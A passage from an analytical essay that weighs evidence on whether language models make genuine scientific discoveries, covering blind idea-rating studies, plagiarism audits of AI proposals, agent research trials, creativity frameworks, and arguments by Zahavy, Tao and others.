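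Araujo's objection somewhat weakens the claim to have discovered the diary, because the 2014 dissertation shows that it was already known. The model brought it to the attention of a different field. The diary is still a useful find, because it has 162 pages and includes extracts copied from fur-company records, some of which may no longer exist anywhere else. The objection doesn't affect the attribution unless somebody can point to an earlier one, and Araujo doesn't do so in the posts Twitchy quotes.

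The model attributed the drawings to the traveller in the letters, an idea that was new and turned out to be right. None of the documents named the artist. Frobisher and Askin had no reason to mention a sketchbook, and the album doesn't mention Chabot. One could still say that the model had no new idea because it only joined existing documents, and Humphries himself accepts that what it did can be described as a better kind of search.

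This closely resembles the kind of connection Patel asked about in 2023, but it falls short of his example. Humphries directed the model to the puzzle, so it did not find the link unprompted. The answer is also a fact about one man, whereas Patel had in mind a link that could lead to a cure.

Humphries sees the case as a sign that the progress in mathematics is spreading to fields without definite answers. But an attribution does have a definite answer, which the right document can confirm. So does an old cipher, since a wrong key normally produces gibberish. UNIAN's *Нейромережа GPT-6.2 Astra за 22 хвилини розгадала історичну таємницю 200-річної давнини* mentions two ciphers that models reportedly broke in 2026. GPT-6 Astra took six hours to break one of Napoleon's, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to break one that had gone unread for 373 years. Historians spend much of their effort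 on questions without definite answers, such as why one fur company outlasted its rival. If a model gave a new answer to that question, historians would have to spend years weighing it against the alternatives, much as philosophers do with a distinction.

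## How good are their research ideas in controlled comparisons?

The 1808 sketchbook is a single success, and nobody has counted the similar puzzles that models failed to solve. Several studies avoid this problem by sampling research ideas from a model and grading every one. Most of these studies concern machine learning, where a researcher can test an idea on a computer within a few months.

### Blind ratings of proposals

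Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Every proposal had to be about new ways of prompting a language model, because such projects are cheap to run. The team paired each human proposal with one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same topic.

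Claude searched for related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. After duplicates were removed, Claude compared the remaining ideas in pairs to find the best. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in a single style, so that reviewers could not recognise the source from the prose. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews. Some had also written proposals, so 104 people took part in all.

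On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave Claude's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This 0.8-point difference is a little under half a standard deviation, and it was statistically significant however the team grouped the reviews. The overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When one of the researchers picked the best of Claude's ideas by hand, the novelty score rose to 5.81 and the overall score to 5.34.

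The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half put near the top and the bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a large machine-learning conference agreed 72% of the time.

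Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude wrote on each topic were distinct, and the share of new ones kept falling as it wrote more.

### Scores before and after the work

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out research ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

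The table shows the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after this work.

| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas | Extra fall for model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences look significant on every measure except novelty, but this exaggerates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project. The study shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that the human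 ideas were better.

The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will succeed. One wrote that a model's idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. With experimental results in hand, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. A model's idea for more empathetic answers, for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, poorly chosen measurements and high computing requirements, which they had hardly mentioned when reviewing the proposals.

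Some of the model's plans were also unrealistic. One proposed having native speakers of several languages judge the outputs, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the results.

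Weak execution is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The people who worked on the model's ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but they were slightly more familiar with the topics, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

The first round of ratings predicted the second poorly for both human and model ideas. This weakens the 2024 finding and any later claim that a model has good ideas because experts liked how the ideas sounded.

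### Proposals that copied existing methods

Reviewers can also give an idea a high novelty score because they don't know of an earlier paper that contains it. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing work to explain why an idea was not new, but nobody had told the reviewers to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that ideas had been copied and to look for the source.

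The experts examined 50 documents written by models. Thirty-six were new proposals on 12 topics, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same method as in the 2024 study. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published. The other ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that carries out machine-learning projects and writes them up.

The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1, completely original, to 5, a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check every 4 and 5, and lowered the score when those authors disagreed. The authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) with the cases where the authors could not be reached. Only two documents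 got a 1.

In the clearest example, Claude proposed a way to measure a model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" of its answers. The graph was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name, and the other steps of the two methods matched too. The proposal was one of the four that Si and colleagues had chosen to publish, and their reviewers had missed the resemblance.

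The system that wrote the proposals used Claude to check them for copying by searching a database of papers and comparing the closest matches. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of check on 480 proposals that they had GPT-4o copy from known papers. It caught 51% with Claude and 69% with GPT-4o. When they gave the models the source paper, both caught 89%, so the search was the weaker step. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals they tested it on.

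People told to look for copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. More seriously, the experts examined no human proposals. Researchers also reinvent methods without knowing it, so the study doesn't show that models do this more often. Still, about a quarter of these documents were rediscoveries, or close to it, even though a program had already screened them.

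### The AI Scientist's accepted paper

Three of the AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases. A later version of the system did better. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers came from a machine. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

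One system chose a small question, ran experiments and wrote a paper that reviewers considered good enough for a workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why one such success is weak evidence of the quality of the research. NeurIPS, another large conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Reviewers often work outside their speciality and aren't expected to verify every detail.

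Unreported failures are another concern, since producing a paper automatically costs little. For this test, Sakana did report that two of the three papers failed. But one success in three gives only a very rough idea of the success rate, and it leaves out any papers the system wrote but Sakana didn't submit.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried to get a more reliable judgement by asking people who had spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and web access. One of the original authors then graded its paper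 as a conference reviewer would.

Both authors rejected the result. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

The agents had few problems with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment, and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Eleven of the team's colleagues had made predictions beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

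The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable, and both authors said they resembled their own. Problems began after an experiment gave a disappointing result. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them within about ten hours, and never made a fundamentally new start. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

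The agents also had access to AI reviewers, whose criticisms often matched those of the human experts. In response, the agents usually added qualifications or narrowed their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The execution study required people to carry out a model's method as written, so it could not test whether the model would have rescued a failing idea after seeing the results. Here the agents had that chance and mostly didn't take it. They did make a few interesting findings, including that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

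The team repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found more realistic data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human researcher was given six days to answer either question, so the study compares the agents with the standard of a top conference, not with people working to the same deadline.

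### A narrower range of ideas

Grading ideas one at a time can hide a lack of variety, because each idea may be sensible even if most of them follow the same pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for such patterns using 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model for a new idea.

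GPT-5.4-mini then classified why each idea was worth pursuing and what kind of method it used. In 12% of the human papers, the motivation was to connect separate lines of work. For the models this share ranged from 47% to 64%. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human papers and in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find where it fails.

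The comparison somewhat favours this result because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers they had received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction and knew far more than a handful of abstracts. The models' individual ideas were not necessarily shallow, since the classifier marked only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as superficial combinations, compared with 21% for a small model, Qwen3-8B.

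Models rely on some of the papers they receive more than others. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 machine-learning ideas with ten open models. To see where an idea came from, they removed one of eight supplied papers at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the idea's text. In 79% of the ideas they traced, one or two papers had the most influence on every part of the idea.

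This suggests that simply changing the papers could make the ideas more varied. Ideas based on the same eight papers were less varied than ideas written with no papers. But when the team pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of its five ways of choosing papers gave more variety than using none, by 10% to 18%.

### How much help a model needs to reach a later idea

Another question is whether a model would have thought of an idea that researchers later published. Waiting for it to do so by chance could take an impossible number of attempts, so *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses a version of the game Twenty Questions to measure how much help the model needs to reach the idea.

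The model asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown paper and gives each answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the best answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help, which is one bit for a probability of 50% and three bits for 12.5%. The game ends when the first model proposes an idea that a third model accepts as essentially the same as the paper's.

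Suppose that the answers cost K bits in total. If the model had picked its own answers at random using its stated probabilities, it would have followed the same path with probability

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … = 2^(−K).

If the answers a model receives total K bits, its chance of reaching the idea without help is at least 2^(−K), ignoring a small correction for uncertain verdicts. The chance may be higher because other paths could lead to the same idea. In a simplified example with residual networks, a well-known design for image recognition, three answers total 7.38 bits, so the chance is at least 1 in 167.

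The real test used 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after the team removed any that the models recognised by title. The median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open model GLM 5.3. A result of 70 bits guarantees a chance of only about 1 in 10²¹.

That doesn't mean the models almost never have good ideas, because there are so many possible papers that any particular one is unlikely. Wen and colleagues tested only models, and a human expert might need just as much help to guess what another group was about to publish.

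The models could usually get close to a topic with little help, and needed most of the help to find the specific concepts in a paper's solution. In Opus 5's successful runs, finding the right research field took about 12 of the 72 bits of help on average, and supplying key terms took 44. One paper described a shared library of skills for AI agents. A model reached the general idea of a reusable skill library after 33 bits, but needed 62 to learn that the paper organised the skills in an "ontology", a catalogue of how they relate to one another.

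### Newer models and other sciences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the ideas for the execution study and most of the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined. It dates from 2024, so the size of the fall and the 24% rate of copying don't describe the models of late 2026. Studies by Kirgis, Chen, Wen and their colleagues tested newer models, but none had people carry out human and model ideas side by side, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

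The evidence on whether newer models have better ideas is mixed. In a preliminary test that asked only for the right general direction, GLM 5.3 needed a median of 53 bits, compared with 101 for GLM 5.2. Both started from the same base model, so the gain came from later training. Wang and colleagues checked ideas against papers on the web and found no significant change in novelty between open models from 2025 and their 2026 successors. In that study, models scored the ideas, and their novelty scores agreed only moderately with those of three human raters.

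It is also unclear how far the findings apply outside machine learning. The execution study covered only prompting methods, which are easy to invent and often closely resemble one another, so accidental copying is probably more common than in a less crowded field. A new prompt succeeds if it beats other prompts on a test, and even experts find it hard to predict by how much it will, whereas a chemist can often rule out a proposed reaction from known principles before anyone tries it.

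The preference for connecting existing work seems to extend beyond machine learning, since Chen and colleagues found it in both their machine-learning and natural-science papers. But they classified the ideas without testing any. A low success rate would matter more in a laboratory science than in machine learning, because ideas can take longer to test. The researchers in the execution study could test a prompting idea in about 100 hours, while a biologist may need a year to test one idea in animals.

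## Do the results contain new concepts, or known ones combined?

Chen and colleagues found that language models propose connecting existing lines of work far more often than human researchers do. They looked only at untested ideas, but the same question applies to the confirmed discoveries, because a proof can be new even if every concept in it is decades old.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

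The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort the methods researchers have tried with language models.

Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in a new way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which turns the fingers cold and white, have unusually thick blood. He connected these findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. This is very close to the kind of link Patel asked for in 2023.

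Exploratory creativity means searching a space whose rules people already know. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table, for example, he left gaps for missing elements and predicted their properties. Chemists later found several, including gallium and germanium.

Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. For two thousand years, geometers assumed that you can draw exactly one parallel to a line through any point outside it. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out a geometry without this assumption.

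A critic can often redescribe a transformation as the exploration of a larger space. Bolyai and Lobachevsky, for example, kept most of Euclid's axioms, so perhaps they were only exploring the possible sets of axioms. The claim that models merely combine and explore is therefore hard to refute, because a critic can always widen the space after seeing the result.

Some of the confirmed results are easy to classify. The phage hypothesis is a combination of published facts, and the attribution of the 1808 sketchbook is a combination of documents from different archives. The 512-point cap set and the Jacobian counterexample are explorations, because mathematicians had long ago stated the conditions such objects must meet. The proof for Erdős problem 728 is also an exploration, because it adapts a known method.

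It is less clear whether the unit distance disproof contains a new concept. It looks like a combination, because it applies algebraic number theory, an old field, to a problem in geometry. But according to Will Sawin, its central step, a move to ever richer number systems, had not been obvious to any human. The Riemann proof also combines two known tools, Stepanov's method and theta lifts, in a chain of steps whose length surprised Alpöge.

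No concept from these proofs seems to have come into wide use on other problems, which would be a sign of a transformed field. But the Riemann proof was only two weeks old at the start of December 2026, and recognition can take far longer. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of planets moving in circles around the Sun predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. An automatic scorer that graded theories by accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model.

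Tao told Patel that Johannes Kepler, who built on Copernicus, first tried to fit the five regular solids into the five gaps between the six known planets. Kepler thought the theory was beautiful, but it was wrong. Patel called this part of the interview "Kepler was a high temperature LLM", referring to the setting that, when raised, makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. So a person or model that produces many wrong ideas may still be capable of a transformational one.

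Shahhosseini and colleagues concluded that existing methods tend to stay within the first two of Boden's kinds of creativity. They suspect that training a model to predict the next token, or the network's design, may limit its creativity. But they classified methods by how they work and did not evaluate their output. For example, they expect a system to produce combinations if it reads related papers before proposing an idea. Their paper also predates the 2026 proofs.

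### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a more detailed reason to think that models can't invent new foundations for a science. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter. It shows a scientist beginning with experience, jumping by intuition to a set of axioms, deducing their consequences and comparing those with experience.

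Zahavy describes the steps with three types of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained them with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from the bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
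- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain it. All the beans in the bag are white, and there are white beans on the table, so they probably came from the bag.

He thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

When Einstein began work on the theory in 1907, Newton's law of gravity seemed to need no replacement. In Newton's physics an object has an inertial mass mᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass m_g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object therefore accelerates at

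a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g.

Everything falls at the same rate if inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and experiments before general relativity had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct. It might have kept Newton's theory and explained the drift by adding Vulcan.

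Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box seem to fall at the same rate because the floor accelerates toward them. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent, and this equivalence principle explained why an object's inertial and gravitational masses are equal.

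Einstein took eight years to work out the rest of general relativity. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly found the right equations, but they wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law in weak fields, and set them aside for two years. Zahavy concedes that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and even catch this mistake. But he argues that it couldn't supply the equivalence principle, because it has never experienced falling. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

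The point about missing errors applies to a program that fits planetary data, but much less to a language model. If a model were trained on the physics of 1907, its training data would cover electric and magnetic fields as well as a theory of gravity that acts across empty space. Zahavy himself thinks an AI that searched the literature for inconsistencies could find the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's physics. That conflict would have been a reason to look for a new theory, even without new data.

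Models have also made small abductions. The co-scientist's phage hypothesis explained a surprising fact, and a model attributed the sketchbook to a man whose journey would explain the drawings. Zahavy accepts that some existing puzzle tests require a leap to the most plausible explanation. His claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the jump therefore depends on the idea that physical axioms have to come from bodily experience. The main evidence for this is Einstein's report that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This is one physicist's account of how he worked, and it doesn't rule out reaching the same principle another way.

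The results in mathematics raise a further difficulty for Zahavy's view. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one usually means guessing an object or an intermediate statement from which the theorem would follow. OpenAI's model made such a guess when it changed number systems to disprove the unit distance conjecture, since that choice did not follow from the axioms. Zahavy limits his proposed remedy to the physical sciences, but he thinks the jump is necessary in every field, so he has to explain how a system that he says cannot jump made guesses like this one.

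By early December 2026, no model had proposed a new physical principle from scarce observations and had it confirmed by experiment. The gluon formula generalised cases that people had already calculated. The quantum gravity preprint began with what seems to have been Chandrasekaran's idea, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* counts the preprint as a failure. But the record so far doesn't establish a limit in the models' structure.

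### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Zahavy also cites a 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT that tested whether a model that predicts planetary motion well has learned the law behind it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, the team simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote the planets' coordinates as 20 billion tokens. They trained a network with 109 million weights on these sequences, as a language model is trained, and its predicted paths were nearly perfect.

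Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To see whether the network had learned anything equivalent, the researchers had it predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that described its answers. They call this an inductive bias probe, because it tests how a model guesses when it meets a new but related task.

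The network's predicted forces were badly wrong, and the formula that fitted them did not resemble Newton's. The formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the network had not learned a single consistent law. The researchers concluded that it relied on rules of thumb that worked for particular cases.

A network can predict a planet's path without computing the force on it. A lone planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, and a few positions determine the whole curve. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Training rewarded the network for continuing the curve, so a method that did this without using force would have scored just as well.

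The team also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by putting the orbital data in their prompts. These models also predicted the paths accurately but gave strange force laws, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. This result is more worrying because it suggests that a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it in a situation where it holds.

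As *The Algorithmic Bridge* notes, the small network had about one ten-thousandth as many weights as the largest language models, so its failure is weak evidence about what they would learn from the same data. It was also trained only on coordinates. A scientist looking for a law does more than extend a series of numbers, and an agent can too, by writing a program that tries many formulas on the data. Zahavy mentions earlier programs of this general type, which extracted equations from measurements and rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion.

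The experiment is a good reason not to treat accurate prediction as evidence that a model has found an explanation. The same caution applies to C2S-Scale's prediction about silmitasertib. Cell tests supported the prediction but didn't show that the model had learned why the drug works. *The Algorithmic Bridge* presented the experiment as the answer to Patel's question about why models had made no discoveries, but it is at most part of the answer, because models that may have learned physics badly still solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

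### Imitation and unwritten knowledge

Thomas Wolf complains that models only fill in blanks between known facts. A more technical version of this complaint concerns supervised learning, which adjusts a model's weights to reproduce the right answers in a set of examples. Nobody can include the answer to an unsolved problem in those examples, so supervised learning alone seems unable to produce a discovery.

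One reply is that people discover most things by combining known facts. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, trace this view to Einstein, who wrote of "combinatory play", and to the writer Arthur Koestler, who thought creativity connects frames of thought that people had kept apart. Einstein is also cited for the opposing view, as an example of a thinker who went beyond recombining known ideas. The reply shows that a combination can be a real discovery, but it doesn't show that language models find the valuable combinations.

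FunSearch is better evidence because its model, which had learned only by imitating code, found a new cap set when a scorer selected its good attempts. So the claim about supervised learning may be correct when a model works alone, but we can't infer from it what the same model can do when something checks its output.

Current models have gone beyond imitation, because training on problems with checkable answers can reward reasoning that no person ever wrote. The argument that supervised learning limits models to imitation therefore fails for today's reasoning models in mathematics and programming. It remains a serious concern in subjects like philosophy, where no program can check whether a new answer is good.

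Another objection is that models learn from written text, which leaves out some of what scientists know. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper in their field. The physicists had relied mostly on tacit knowledge, a kind of judgement they couldn't fully state and had built up largely by talking within a closed group of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that models are therefore unreliable in the early stages of a subject, before experts have put their judgements in print.

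Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show with three doors. ChatGPT failed an altered version in 2023, but about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new text about the puzzle or to corrections by the companies, rather than to better reasoning. When they invented another version, the models' answers differed starkly from a human panel's.

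Models can pick up the answers to puzzles from web pages, but that can't explain the best results of 2026, because no page contained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The point about knowledge shared in conversation holds up better. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, someone who knew the field might have heard about the Copenhagen group's work from colleagues. Proving a theorem requires less of this knowledge because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what experts think, although they still decide whether the result matters.

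### Tao's complaint about understanding

On 27 November 2026, a week after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Terence Tao complained on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that AI gives mathematicians "answers without insight, without understanding", as quoted in a Chinese summary of the interview on Sina. He was not calling the models weak. In September, Tao (2026) had published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, which accepts that models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics.

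He compared research to hiking in search of a distant waterfall. Hikers draw maps, turn back from dead ends and sometimes glimpse a finer waterfall that others can look for later. He said using AI is like flying there in "a helicopter with no windows", taking a photograph and going home. When only people could solve hard problems, they had to learn about the surrounding subject to reach the answer, but with models people can now get the answer without that learning.

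Tao had described the same loss in March. According to The Decoder, he wrote that people who work out a proof also gain expertise, find new questions and record instructive failures, and that AI-assisted proofs lose these benefits.

In the podcast, Tao also blamed the companies' incentives. They train models on mathematics to make them better at other tasks, so the proofs are a by-product. "They're sitting on this pile of toxic waste", he said, and they do only minimal cleaning up (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). Of the Riemann proof, he said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*).

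Henry Cohn, a mathematician who wrote a guest post for Tao's blog, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding matters to people outside mathematics too, because it can't be separated from usefulness. In his view, people who lack understanding don't know which answers they need, so they can't simply use mathematics as a service that returns answers on request.

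The counter-view is that understanding can come after the proof. Others soon shortened the Riemann code, and *Defector* reported that Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument. Difficult human proofs also take time to understand. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians needed about three years to write out complete accounts. But Perelman understood his own proof and could answer questions about it, whereas Alpöge has admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around his.

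Tao partly accepts the counter-view. He suggested letting AI find the "first awful solution" and having mathematicians make it clear, so that they become more like chefs than hunters. He also noted that some classic textbooks contain no new theorems but have been more valuable in the long run than the papers they explained. This plan makes sense only if the awful solutions contain something worth explaining, so his remark about the Riemann proof is best read as a judgement on the proof soon after it appears, before mathematicians have made it clear.

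Whether people understand a result is a separate question from whether it contains a new concept. The hypercube in AlphaEvolve's program for card orders was new, but people found it only by reading the code. A proof from which mathematicians learn nothing today may contain a concept that somebody extracts next year, or it may be a long calculation with no general idea.

In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician in Knoxville says he thinks current models could have sped up the development of compressed sensing but would not have asked the right questions by themselves. Researchers developed this method in the mid-2000s to reconstruct an image from far fewer scans. Before then, patients had to lie still in an MRI scanner for half an hour or more. Asking a current model to invent compressed sensing would not test his claim, because the model was trained on text that describes it.

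### A model trained only on old texts

Researchers could test whether a model can produce a new concept by training it only on texts from before the concept was discovered. Zahavy asks whether an AI with Einstein's knowledge could invent general relativity, which suggests the best-known version of this test. Researchers would train a model from scratch on texts written before 1907 and ask it what is wrong with the physics of the day. If it arrived at the equivalence principle, it could not have copied the idea from Einstein.

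The experiment is hard to do well. Old books circulate in later editions with modern introductions and footnotes, and a few wrongly dated pages could reveal the discovery. The further training that makes a model follow instructions could also reveal it, if people use present-day answers for that training. The question itself can reveal it too. For example, asking whether gravity and acceleration are the same thing supplies the idea that Einstein had to find. The graders know the right theory and may read it into a vague answer, so they would also need to count the wrong theories the model proposed.

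A success would be strong evidence that models can invent new foundations, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1907 than the trillions of tokens used to train current models, so the model might fail because it is weak. Compressed sensing would be a fairer test in this respect, because researchers could train the model on text up to about 2003, including the early web. But the ideas behind a recent discovery may already have been circulating in talks and drafts.

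Artiles and colleagues ran a much smaller test of this type, though not with a general language model. They took 16,068 papers about language models and broke the methods down into 273 recurring building blocks, or "idea atoms". Three atoms make a possible research idea, which gives 3,353,896 combinations. A small network then scored how well the atoms in a combination S fit together:

C(S) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

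where n is the number of atoms and aₜ is the atom at position t. The score is high if atoms like these tend to occur in the same paper. A second network estimated how close each combination was to the past work of existing authors.

For the test, the team built everything from papers published before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in papers from 2025. They selected less than 1% of the possible combinations and found the later ones at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. A selection of 0.5%, for example, would contain about 18% of the combinations published in 2025. The rate was much lower for strictly novel combinations, reaching 3.24 times chance when the team favoured ideas far from existing authors' work.

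So the literature before 2025 contained information about which ideas would come next, but mostly about the less original ones. Artiles and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked each for 300 novel and feasible combinations. The models' choices were less varied than those of the team's own method, even when a model was shown all its earlier choices. This supports the view that, without further guidance, models repeatedly choose ideas from the popular parts of a field.

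*Priced Guidance* comes closer to testing language models in this way, because it measured how much help they needed to reach the ideas in recent papers they did not recognise. Neither experiment tests for Boden's third kind of creativity. Artiles and colleagues' method can only rearrange its 273 atoms, so it cannot propose a new one, and the papers in *Priced Guidance* are ordinary deep-learning research that mostly works within an existing framework.

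## How much does a lack of cases prove when use is heavy?

Nobody has yet trained a strong model only on texts from before a discovery and asked it to make that discovery. Sceptics have usually relied on simpler evidence. By early 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using language models, but hardly anyone could name a discovery that had come from one, and sceptics took this as a sign that the models could not make discoveries. The strength of this argument depends on how many discoveries people should have heard about by then if the models could make them.

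### The expected number of visible discoveries

A discovery is visible when somebody has recognised a new and correct result, checked it, published it and credited a model. The expected number of visible discoveries is

λ = N × a × c × r × p,

where

- N is the number of uses,
- a is the share of uses that are serious attempts at an open question,
- c is the chance that such an attempt gives a new and correct result,
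- r is the chance that somebody recognises the result for what it is, and
- p is the chance that somebody publishes it and credits the model.

If each use has a small chance q of leading to a visible discovery, the chance that none of the N uses does is (1 − q)^N, which is very close to e^(−Nq). Since Nq is λ, the chance of hearing about no discoveries is e^(−λ).

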